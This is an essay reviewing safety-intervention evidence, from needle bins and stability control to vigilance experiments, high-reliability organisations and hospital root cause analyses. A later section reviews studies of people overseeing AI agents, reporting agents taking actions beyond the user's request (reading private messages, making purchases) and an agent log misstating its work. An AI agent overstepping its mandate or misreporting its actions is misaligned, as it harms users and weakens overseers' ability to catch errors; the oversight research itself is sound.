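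The measured effect of the bins also depends on which injuries researchers count. Sharps injuries of every kind fell by only 15% in the same study, because a bin cannot prevent a nurse from being injured at the bedside. Combining that 15% with the result for the knife gives a pooled odds ratio of about 0.84 instead of 0.28. Both figures are correct, because the bin blocked the failure path it targeted, but that path accounted for a small part of the danger to staff.

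Other studies found large effects over longer periods. Logging companies in West Virginia that switched from chainsaws to tree-felling machines for some of their most dangerous work had an odds ratio of 0.27 (0.14–0.52), compared with the rest of the state's industry. A separate safety programme for West Virginia loggers, which offered eight hours of training, site visits and incentives, had an odds ratio of 1.00 (0.44–2.27). This suggests that the machines were more effective than the programme, although companies that buy them may differ in other ways that affect safety, such as the steepness of the land they cut.

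Accidents at a paper mill fell by more than half after engineers redesigned a production line. But the department had started with about six times the accident rate of the comparison department. Exceptionally high rates tend to fall even without intervention (regression to the mean), so the redesign may not explain the whole drop.

Dyreborg and colleagues emphasize whether workers have to choose to use a device. In two studies of hospitals that introduced safer needle devices and removed the old ones, needle injuries fell by 80% and 51%. A Texas hospital introduced safety syringes and needle-free drips but left the older equipment available, and its needle injuries fell by 22%. Equipment for lifting patients had mixed results, and in one study staff seldom used it.

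The pooled time series support this idea less clearly than the reviewers suggest. The odds ratio was 0.58 (0.46–0.71) for devices that work without a decision by the worker and 0.55 (0.30–1.01) for devices that need one. The second estimate is slightly better but much less certain. The case for automatic protection therefore rests mainly on comparisons between individual hospitals and on the plausible mechanism.

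Protective equipment, at the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, can also be very effective. A Norwegian metalworking company made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell 93%, from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and stayed low for ten years. This was a single workplace with no comparison group, but the rule targeted one injury with one piece of equipment, and supervisors could easily see whether anyone was breaking it.

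### Combined programmes and safety climate

Programmes that combined measures for individuals with changes to the organisation had good results in the controlled before-and-after studies but a weak result in the only randomised trial that measured injuries. In that trial, businesses received a list of recommendations for preventing crime and chose which to carry out.

Packages that included an engineering or administrative control were more likely to work, but it is usually impossible to tell how much the other parts contributed. For example, one hospital programme combined a slide show, posters, training and new equipment for drawing blood, and cut needle injuries by about 90%. The equipment may have caused nearly all of the reduction, or staff may have needed the training to use it properly.

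A study of nail guns came closer to separating the effects of equipment and training. American house builders gradually adopted guns with a safer trigger, while more of their carpenters received training. Over four years the injury rate per hour of use fell by 43%. The researchers recorded which trigger each worker used and whether the worker had been trained, and they estimated that the trigger prevented more injuries than the training in every year.

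The best result for safety climate came from an industrial plant where researchers tried to change how supervisors dealt with safety. Minor injuries fell sharply, with an odds ratio of 0.25 (0.11–0.58). Supervisors' attention is a very generic safeguard, so this result suggests that generic measures can work, but it comes from a single study of minor injuries with a short follow-up. In other studies, climate scores, workers' behaviour and injuries did not change together. Dyreborg and colleagues found limited evidence that setting safety goals for groups and giving them feedback had no effect.

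### Training changes behaviour, but fewer injuries are harder to show

Most measures aimed at individuals had little or no measurable effect on injuries. The largest trial of this kind used classes, practice and individual coaching to teach about 4,000 American postal workers how to protect their backs. The odds ratio for injury was 1.11 (0.90–1.37), so the programme could have prevented at most about a tenth of the injuries.

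Many of the other results are much less precise, so "no effect" here means that the studies did not detect an effect. The interval for teaching, for example, runs from 0.56 to 1.46, which is compatible with anything from a 44% fall in injuries to a 46% rise.

In *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012) looked only at training. Across 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007, they found strong evidence that training improves workers' behaviour, but insufficient evidence that it reduces symptoms, injuries or illness.

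These findings are compatible. Training might change a habit that seldom leads to injury, the change might fade, or a trial might include too few injuries to show a real benefit. Robson and colleagues advised employers to keep training their workers but not to expect large effects on health. Dyreborg and colleagues likewise cautioned that training has an essential role alongside other measures. For example, someone has to explain a retractable needle to a nurse who has never seen one.

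Other reviewers are more hopeful about behavioural programmes. Bowdler, Steijn and van der Beek (2023), in *Effective Components of Behavioural Interventions Aiming to Reduce Injury within the Workplace*, examined 19 earlier reviews, 11 of which reported some reduction in injuries or accidents. But in ten of the 19, the reviewers warned that their evidence was weak, and some of the programmes included measures that go well beyond behaviour. Bowdler and colleagues concluded that programmes work better when they combine several approaches and fit the workers.

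Safety education at school may also reduce injuries at work. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a review of safety education for young workers, includes a French study that followed 755 of them. Those who had learned about safety at school had about half the injury rate of those who had not. The pupils were not assigned at random, however, so the teaching may not explain the whole difference. Workers with first-aid training also had 32% fewer injuries, although first aid treats an injury that has already happened. The course may have made them more careful in general, or people who were already careful may have been more likely to take it.

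### Laws and inspections

The effect of a safety law depends heavily on what it requires. After a US law required hospitals to use safer needle devices, needle injuries fell by about 32%, which Dyreborg and colleagues considered the clearest result among the laws they reviewed. A rule requiring training in surface mines had no consistent effect. Permanently disabling injuries fell, but the pattern for injuries of other severities was not what the rule would be expected to produce. Another law made education compulsory for teenage tractor drivers, but it had no detectable effect on road accidents.

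Studies of laws that require physical safeguards do not always find a benefit either. American "lockout" rules require companies to isolate machines from their power supply during maintenance. Deaths declined, but after researchers adjusted for other trends, the odds ratio was 1.05 (0.87–1.27). Poor compliance could explain this. The effects of laws in general are also hard to measure with time series, because companies often start changing their practices during the years of debate before a law takes effect.

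Inspections have a small effect, if any. The controlled studies suggest about 5% fewer injuries after one to three years, and the effect appears larger when inspectors impose penalties. The only randomised trial, in Ontario, found no effect. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* gives two long-term figures, 0.96 in a table and 0.77 in the text. The smaller effect, 0.96, fits the other results better.

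Small effects can still matter if they reach enough people. The European Union has about 3.2 million accidents a year that keep someone off work for at least four days. A 5% reduction across all workplaces would prevent 160,000 of them.

### Few studies compare the measures directly

The ranking of engineering above behaviour comes almost entirely from comparing different studies. For example, a needle device tested in an Australian hospital is ranked above a lecture tested in an Iranian one. The studies differ in their workers, hazards, research quality and how staff reported injuries, and any of these differences could affect the ranking.

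Two studies in the review each tested an engineering measure alongside a behavioural one. In the study of box-opening knives, the odds ratio was 0.51 (0.19–1.37) for the safer knife and 0.91 (0.39–2.12) for training. In a Dutch hospital trial, the odds ratio was 0.72 (0.29–1.83) for safer injection needles and 0.45 (0.15–1.31) for a one-hour workshop on needle injuries, so the workshop had the better estimate. All four intervals include 1, so the results are compatible with almost any ranking of the measures.

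The Swedish telephone company Televerket compared four ways of changing how its staff drove. After two years, the odds ratio for accidents was 0.53 for group discussions, 0.60 for nearly eight hours of driver training, 0.72 for a group bonus for avoiding accidents, and 1.39 for a safety campaign with films and pamphlets, though chance could explain the last result. The results suggest that behavioural measures vary widely in effectiveness. But each accident reduced the whole group's bonus, which gave drivers a reason to hide small ones, and the reviewers were concerned that the discussions had influenced reporting too.

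### Stability control and driving lessons

Larger studies of ordinary motorists show a sharper contrast. Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car begins to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring the car back on course. The driver doesn't have to notice the skid or know how to correct it.

In *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control* (2007), Jennifer Dang of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration compared vehicles with and without the system. As a control, she used types of crash that the system could hardly affect. With stability control, fatal single-vehicle crashes were 36% less common in cars and 63% less common in vans, pickups and sport utility vehicles.

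Katharine Ker and colleagues found 24 randomised trials of education for licensed drivers for their 2003 Cochrane review, *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*. Most of the courses were remedial, for drivers with poor records. The pooled relative risk of a crash was 0.98 (0.96–1.01). Unlike the workplace studies of teaching, these trials were large enough to rule out a big benefit, since the interval allows a reduction of at most 4%. Traffic offences fell by about 4%, so the courses may have changed behaviour slightly without a clear effect on crashes.

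The two sets of figures aren't quite comparable. Nobody assigned stability control at random, and Dang's percentages cover only the crashes it is best suited to prevent, whereas the education trials counted crashes of every kind. Stability control reduces total crashes by much less, because most crashes do not begin with a skid. Even so, a reduction of a third or more in a common type of fatal crash is far larger than any reduction the courses achieved.

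A course at Televerket that included skid training seemed to work. The drivers drove for a living, on familiar kinds of road, and their employer was watching the results, which may explain why the outcome differed from that of other skid training. The study was also not randomised.

### Safety caps and careless parents

An engineering control can lose some of its benefit if it makes people less careful. Economists have debated for decades whether this happened with child-resistant packaging, which the United States required for aspirin from 1972 and for most oral prescription drugs from 1974.

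The packaging has to pass a test with children aged about three and a half to just over four. They try to open the closed package for five minutes, watch a demonstration, and try for another five. At least 80% must fail. The cap is therefore a barrier with a measured failure rate, which can be as high as one child in five over ten minutes. It mainly gives an adult time to step in.

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated the benefit of child-resistant caps in a 1996 article, *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs*. He compared the death rate of children under five with the rate he would have expected without the caps, given the trends of the time. The actual rate was up to 45% lower, which amounts to about 460 deaths averted between 1974 and 1992.

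The economist Kip Viscusi had argued the opposite in *The Lulling Effect* (1984). He assumed that parents take care because care has a benefit. A cap that keeps children out reduces the benefit of putting the bottle on a high shelf, so some parents will stop doing so. They may also overestimate the protection from a cap called "childproof", or leave it off because it is hard to open. And a household that becomes careless about its medicines in general will be careless with the ones that have no safety cap.

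Viscusi found that aspirin poisonings had not fallen faster than earlier trends would predict, that a growing share of them involved bottles left open, and that poisonings from other painkillers, which did not yet need safety caps, had increased.

The share of aspirin poisonings from open bottles can grow without parents becoming less careful, so its growth is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. Suppose that 100 children a year swallow aspirin, 40 from open bottles and 60 from closed ones. If caps prevent half of the poisonings from closed bottles and parents are as careful as before, 70 poisonings remain, and the share from open bottles rises from 40% to 57%. The rise in poisonings from other painkillers is harder to dismiss, but those products were also becoming more popular as aspirin declined.

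Rodgers replied in 2002 with a study of aspirin itself. After allowing for falling aspirin use, smaller packages of children's aspirin and the long-term decline in child deaths, he found that the caps had reduced deaths from aspirin by about 34%. He worked for the agency that enforces the rule. Both his result and Viscusi's depend on how well they modelled the trends, because there was no group of American children without the caps to compare.

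The evidence on deaths supports the use of child-resistant caps. Some parents may well have become less careful, as Viscusi argued, and this could lead to more poisonings from products without caps. For medicines with caps, the loss of care does not seem to have cancelled the benefit.

### What these designs cannot settle

Researchers tend to study hazards that are easy to study, and many of those are also easy to fix with engineering controls. Needle injuries are frequent, have obvious physical causes, and happen in large hospitals that keep records. Of the 120 interventions in the Campbell review, 20 targeted needle injuries. The reviewers found no study of engineering controls alone in construction, where the site and the workforce keep changing. The success of safer needles may therefore lead readers to overestimate how well engineering controls work against hazards with less obvious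 causes or less stable settings.

Research on regulation has similar gaps. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, a map of the research in wealthy countries, lists 21 studies of inspections but only two of training initiatives and one of setting standards. The measures with few studies may still be effective.

The choice of outcome can also favour specific measures. Researchers usually judge a needle device by needle injuries, and a general safety campaign by injuries of every kind. A campaign that prevented half of all falls and nothing else might not noticeably reduce the total. For this reason, Dyreborg and colleagues criticise studies that count all injuries together.

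Reported injuries can change without any change in actual injuries. At one American hospital, recorded injuries from handling patients fell immediately after managers introduced lifting equipment and a policy of minimal manual lifting, even though staff hardly used the equipment. The hospital had also begun to charge each unit for its injuries, and the reviewers thought people had probably stopped reporting them.

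This research barely covers rare disasters. Only four of the 100 studies looked specifically at deaths, and those relied on records covering whole industries or states. Nobody runs trials on disasters because they would need too many plants. Suppose each plant of a certain type explodes once in 10,000 years on average, and a new safeguard would halve that risk. A trial with a good chance of detecting the effect would need about 65 explosions across both groups, which means following some 43,000 plants with the safeguard, and as many without it, for ten years.

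This matters most for the broadest generic measures. Researchers became much more interested in safety culture after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, largely because they hoped to prevent other disasters. Dyreborg and colleagues looked for studies that had tested a change in safety culture and found none that they could include.

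## Studies of how reliably people keep watch

A whole safety culture is hard to test in a trial, but one assumption behind it is easy to test. People who promise to stay vigilant assume that someone who knows what to look for will notice it, even if it is rare. Psychologists began testing this in the 1940s. Researchers have since run similar tests on people who check the work of AI systems, and the results look much the same.

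### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer a watch went on. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews and similar teams, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

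Mackworth published his test in 1948. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements, and the participant had to report each skip. Some people watched for an hour, others for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

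Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took a break recovered completely. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline ended within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried to make people more alert. He told one group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should then be on high alert and expect more skips. The warning had no effect. Another group waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their detection rose sharply after the call, although waiting for it had lowered their detection overall.

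The encouragement may not have been what helped. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) class the phone call as an interruption, like the break, and write that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A later experimenter greatly reduced the decline by interrupting people for 30 seconds every five minutes, which fits their interpretation.

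Psychologists also disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates two quantities. The first is sensitivity, d′, which measures how well a person can tell a signal from the background:

d′ = (average response to signals − average response to background) / standard deviation

The second is the person's criterion, or how strong the evidence must be before they report anything. Late in a watch, an observer might see less well, or might see as well as before but be more hesitant to report. Early experiments found examples of both. The observer might also have stopped looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the two. The remedies probably differ. An observer whose attention has drifted needs an interruption, while a hesitant one may only need to know that false alarms are acceptable.

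People's performance does not always decline during a long watch. When experimenters gave people between 6 and 36 sources to monitor, performance hardly fell over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people practised for several hundred trials until they could spot the signal automatically, and their detection then stayed steady. This practice was specific to one signal, unlike general advice to concentrate.

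### Rare targets and reliable machines

Mackworth's skip was over in a moment, whereas an X-ray of a suitcase stays on the screen until the screener moves on. Even with time to look, people miss many targets when targets are rare. In a mock baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners.

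This is partly because people search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. Many real targets are even rarer than those in these experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America.

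Researchers have had trouble fixing this. One team tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them search more slowly. The only one that helped was adding short periods in which targets were common and telling people how they had done, but this also produced more false alarms.

Each improvement to a machine makes its failures rarer, so the person monitoring it becomes less likely to catch the ones that remain. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied a related effect in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions in a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, at a high or a low level.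 For others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. People whose routine had constant reliability caught far fewer of the missed malfunctions than those whose routine varied. In a second experiment, people whose only task was monitoring caught failures well, so competing work seems to be part of the problem.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reported that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also reported that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the tendency to go along with a decision aid when it is wrong.

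### People who check an algorithm's advice

Governments have relied on human checks anyway. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people cannot provide the required oversight, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and help vendors and agencies avoid blame for the harm. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and then get public approval, before adopting an algorithm. Most officials had not yet used a chatbot in 2021, but the policies have not changed much since. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says that a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy.

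Experiments with professionals mostly support Green. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced readers. A real product should be wrong less often than these suggestions were, but the research on rare targets suggests that doctors would then catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

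Training in how to use AI does not stop its errors from misleading people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

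A more specific aid did help in a later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they also saw a rating and a red, amber or green light, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which cue raised the scores, but a doctor can at least use the light to decide which of the six cases to look at again, which a course in critical thinking doesn't make possible.

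A person may also notice what an algorithm recommends and see nothing wrong with it. EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, described an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair.

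### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or buying tickets, and often asks its user for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents are especially hard to supervise because they produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, the user has other work to do, and the user loses the skills needed to catch mistakes as the agent takes over the work.

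In 2026 several teams measured how much supervisors catch. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the actions that overreached.

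Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. The "never" rules stopped all 31 of the excessive actions they covered. The study somewhat overstates people's failures, because it counted some welcome actions as overreach. For example, most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight.

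The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company stopped asking many users of its coding agent to approve each command and gave the job to an automatic classifier. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

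The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may do better on real projects. Still, they succeeded only 13.6% of the time, which means they failed nearly nine times in ten, while an operator in a well-designed system in process engineering typically fails one time in ten.

Anthropic's figures also allow a rough estimate of what a person would add as a second check. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked six of them. A tester placed behind the classifier would therefore have stopped about 5% of the dangerous commands it missed. To qualify as an independent protection layer, the tester would have had to stop at least 90%.

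Some errors don't come with a permission request. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions actually performed. Feedback may have caused the improvement, as it did in Mackworth's experiments, but practice could have too.

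Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had caught the defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide, as people spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and about six on those where they missed it.

In the same experiment, people may have become more watchful after a visible failure, but only briefly. In some tasks the agent's code visibly failed the checks. When the next task contained a hidden defect, people caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one faultless task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks varied a great deal in difficulty, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

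Better displays have not solved the problem so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser. One participant, ordering pizza, believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket, but the basket held only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve people who tried it found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

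*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, a criticism that applies to nearly all the studies in this section. People at work know their own files and suffer the consequences if something goes wrong, but they also get tired, have deadlines and see far more requests than any participant in these studies did.

### Organisations with unusually few accidents

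These experiments test individuals, but the best evidence for general alertness comes from fieldwork on whole organisations. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and an electricity company with a nuclear plant.

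In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe flight operations at sea. Jets take off and land on a short, crowded deck, and the crew is mostly very young and constantly changing. Everyone involved in a landing talks over several channels at once, confirming each step, while experienced people listen for anything that departs from the usual pattern. When the work gets busy, rank matters less, and people defer to whoever knows the job. Even the most junior sailors have the authority, and the duty, to suspend flying if they see a danger, without asking a superior. They aren't punished if they're wrong.

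In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), the psychologist Karl Weick, who had worked with Roberts on flight decks, and his co-authors Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described the habits that such organisations share. The first is "preoccupation with failure", which means that people treat a small fault as a possible symptom of a large one, report near misses, and become uneasy when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. On a carrier, crews walk the length of the deck in a line to pick up debris that a jet engine could suck in. A seaman on the USS Carl Vinson once reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. His superiors diverted all airborne aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and commended him at a ceremony the next day.

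The researchers who did this fieldwork picked organisations that already had good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had bad records, so they could not tell which habits mattered. Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe came closer to a test with a 2007 study in the journal Medical Care. They surveyed about 1,000 nurses in 78 units at ten American hospitals on how far their colleagues had these habits, such as discussing mistakes and how to learn from them, or telling the nurse on the next shift what to look out for. They then compared the answers with the number of medication errors that each unit reported over six months.

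The habits were most strongly linked to fewer errors in units where nurses trusted their manager or made heavy use of care pathways, which are written plans for treating a particular condition. Nobody assigned the habits at random, so well-run units may have had both good habits and few errors. Reported errors are also an imperfect measure of actual errors. In 1996 Amy Edmondson found that some hospital units with better leadership reported more errors, apparently because nurses there were less afraid to admit them. If that happened here, the habits may have prevented more errors than it appears.

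### Do people's adjustments keep systems safe?

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, gives a more general reason to value alert people in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014). If a task goes wrong once in 10,000 times, it goes right the other 9,999, yet safety specialists study almost only the failure. Hollnagel thinks they therefore misunderstand why work usually succeeds. Real conditions never quite match the procedure, so when a colleague is off sick or a pump is missing, people adjust what they do to get the job done safely. The same adjustments occasionally combine to cause an accident, but an organisation that tries to eliminate them with more rules and barriers may lose what was keeping it safe. Hollnagel would rather have it study ordinary work and help people adjust well.

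Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel attacks a caricature, since engineers in fields such as aviation and defence have for decades looked for hazards before anything goes wrong. She agrees that people have to adapt. But operators adapt to what the instruments show, and if the readings are wrong, a sensible adjustment can cause an accident. The designer has to give operators accurate feedback and workable controls, and must not count on them to make up for a bad design.

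Leveson and three colleagues had already questioned the evidence from aircraft carriers and control towers in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Air traffic controllers are alert, but the system's designers also divided the sky into sectors, limited how aircraft pass between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. On this account, much of the safety that seems to come from controllers' vigilance depends on the spacing the designers built in.

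Leveson's argument is stronger than Hollnagel's for failure paths that designers already know about. Vigilance experiments show that we can expect little from a person who watches for such a failure for hours, and Hollnagel's 9,999 successes don't show that adjustments would have prevented the one remaining failure. Hollnagel's argument is stronger for dangers that nobody has listed.

### Giving the watcher something to watch for

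Carrier crews follow specific procedures rather than relying on a resolution to be careful. The deck walk happens at a set time, and the crew know what to look for and what to do when they find it. A sailor who sees a danger also knows how to respond and can act without permission. Process engineers require similar conditions before they give credit to an operator's response.

The crews' habits also fit the laboratory findings. Constant talk interrupts monotony, and drills make responses to particular signals automatic. A rule against punishing false alarms should help observers who hesitate to report what they see. Experiments on AI oversight provide weaker evidence for the same conclusions. Doctors did better when a coloured light marked the doubtful cases. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 3% of its permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans may deserve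 rejection more often, but they also arrive less often and concern something the user has an opinion on. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a few well-chosen points of friction, rotation of supervisors, and training to recognise fatigue. Rotation has the clearest experimental support of the three, from Mackworth's results on breaks.

A company that promises that "staff will monitor the agent and intervene if necessary" could instead promise a specific procedure. The system would automatically block any attempt by the agent to delete data outside its own folder, and an on-call engineer would have ten minutes to examine the attempt. If the engineer did not answer, the deletion would stay blocked. Any engineer could also shut the agent down. The company could then stage such attempts on random days and count how many the engineers handle correctly, which would give the human monitoring a failure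 rate that others can look up.

Most of such a rule covers only the attempts that somebody thought of. Its last part, the power to shut the agent down, also lets an engineer respond to something that no rule covers. The carrier's rule likewise leaves the danger unspecified and specifies only what the sailor may do about it. Whether people use such a power depends partly on how disruptive a stop would be. The Carl Vinson's aircraft had bases on land within reach. A seaman who lost a tool in the middle of an ocean, far from any such base, might have found it harder to speak up.

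## Reviews of the fixes hospitals choose after accidents

Hospital records show which safeguards people choose after something goes wrong, and so complement trials and experiments on which safeguards tend to work. After a serious error, hospital staff usually carry out a root cause analysis, in which a small team works out why the error happened and recommends changes in writing. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required these analyses since 1997, and Hong Kong's public hospitals have a similar rule. Researchers have classified several thousand of the recommendations, and the most common overall is training.

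### The action hierarchy

Many of these researchers grade fixes with the action hierarchy, a ranking from the National Center for Patient Safety at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The version in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) has three levels. A fix ranks higher the less it relies on people remembering to do something correctly. One of the toolkit's examples is a patient who slid off a chair while nurses were washing him in a shower room.

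| Level | Typical measures | After the fall in the shower |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Changes to the building, connectors that fit only one way, simpler processes, standard equipment | Require a shower chair with secure straps |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, extra staff, simulation training with refreshers | Identify patients at risk of falling and have more staff help them shower |
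| Weaker | Ordinary training, new policies, warnings, double checks | Retrain the nurses in the procedure for showering patients |

Even the stronger action depends on people to some extent, because somebody has to fasten the straps.

The hierarchy ranks fixes by type, not by how specific they are. "Tangible involvement by leadership", which can mean talking to staff on a ward visit, counts as a stronger action even though it need not act on any particular failure path. A rule to check drip sites every two hours counts as weaker, although it is specific and easy to audit. Independent checks do rank higher than checks that aren't independent. Having two nurses calculate a dose separately is an intermediate action, while having one nurse look over a colleague's calculation is a weaker one.

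The Institute for Healthcare Improvement asks teams to find at least one stronger or intermediate action for every cause. It accepts that weaker actions are often necessary but considers them unlikely to be enough on their own. The Joint Commission's *Development of Strong Corrective Actions* (2016) gives the same advice and adds that every action needs a measure. A process measure confirms that the hospital carried out the action, and an outcome measure shows whether it worked.

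### What the recommendations contain

*Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined all 214 reports on serious incidents at Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes from October 2016 to September 2018. Nearly two-thirds of the incidents were medication errors that could have killed or permanently harmed someone. Two reviewers classified each recommendation separately, and a third decided where they could not agree. Of the 760 recommendations, 466 (61%) were for training and education, 104 (14%) for further study, and 39 (5%) for reviewing or improving a policy or similar document. Only two were for an engineering control, such as an interlock.

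The reviewers graded further study as weak. They expected some of it to lead to stronger measures later, but until then the hospital has only promised more work.

Some recommendations had little connection to the cause. After a patient received the wrong dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic, the investigators blamed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist, but did not record what had been unclear. They recommended describing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

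In other cases, investigators found the same failure path but recommended very different fixes. Several patients received drugs they were known to be allergic to. Someone had typed the allergy into a free-text box in the electronic record, where the software could not check it against new prescriptions. Some teams recommended training or reminding staff to check allergy histories, which leaves the path open and relies on staff to catch the error. Others recommended converting the free text into entries the software could check, which could block the path.

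Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, studied 302 investigations from 2001 to 2008 at a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State. Only 106 of them proposed any fix. Training made up 20% of the fixes, changes to a process 19.6%, and reinforcement of an existing policy 15.2%. (The article gives the total number of fixes as 731 in one place and 499 in another. The smaller number fits its average of 4.7 per investigation.)

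One of these investigations followed an operation in which the surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators concluded that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", blamed human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at two meetings. By this reasoning, no failure could count against the policy, because any failure would be somebody's mistake. In another sponge case, staff had noticed that the count was wrong and ordered an X-ray, but it did not cover the whole abdomen. The investigators proposed that the surgeon and the radiologist should plan together which area to image, a fix that also relies on people but addresses the step that went wrong.

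Staff continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital investigated each case. Kellogg and colleagues attribute this to weak fixes. That is plausible, but they had no hospital with stronger fixes to compare it with.

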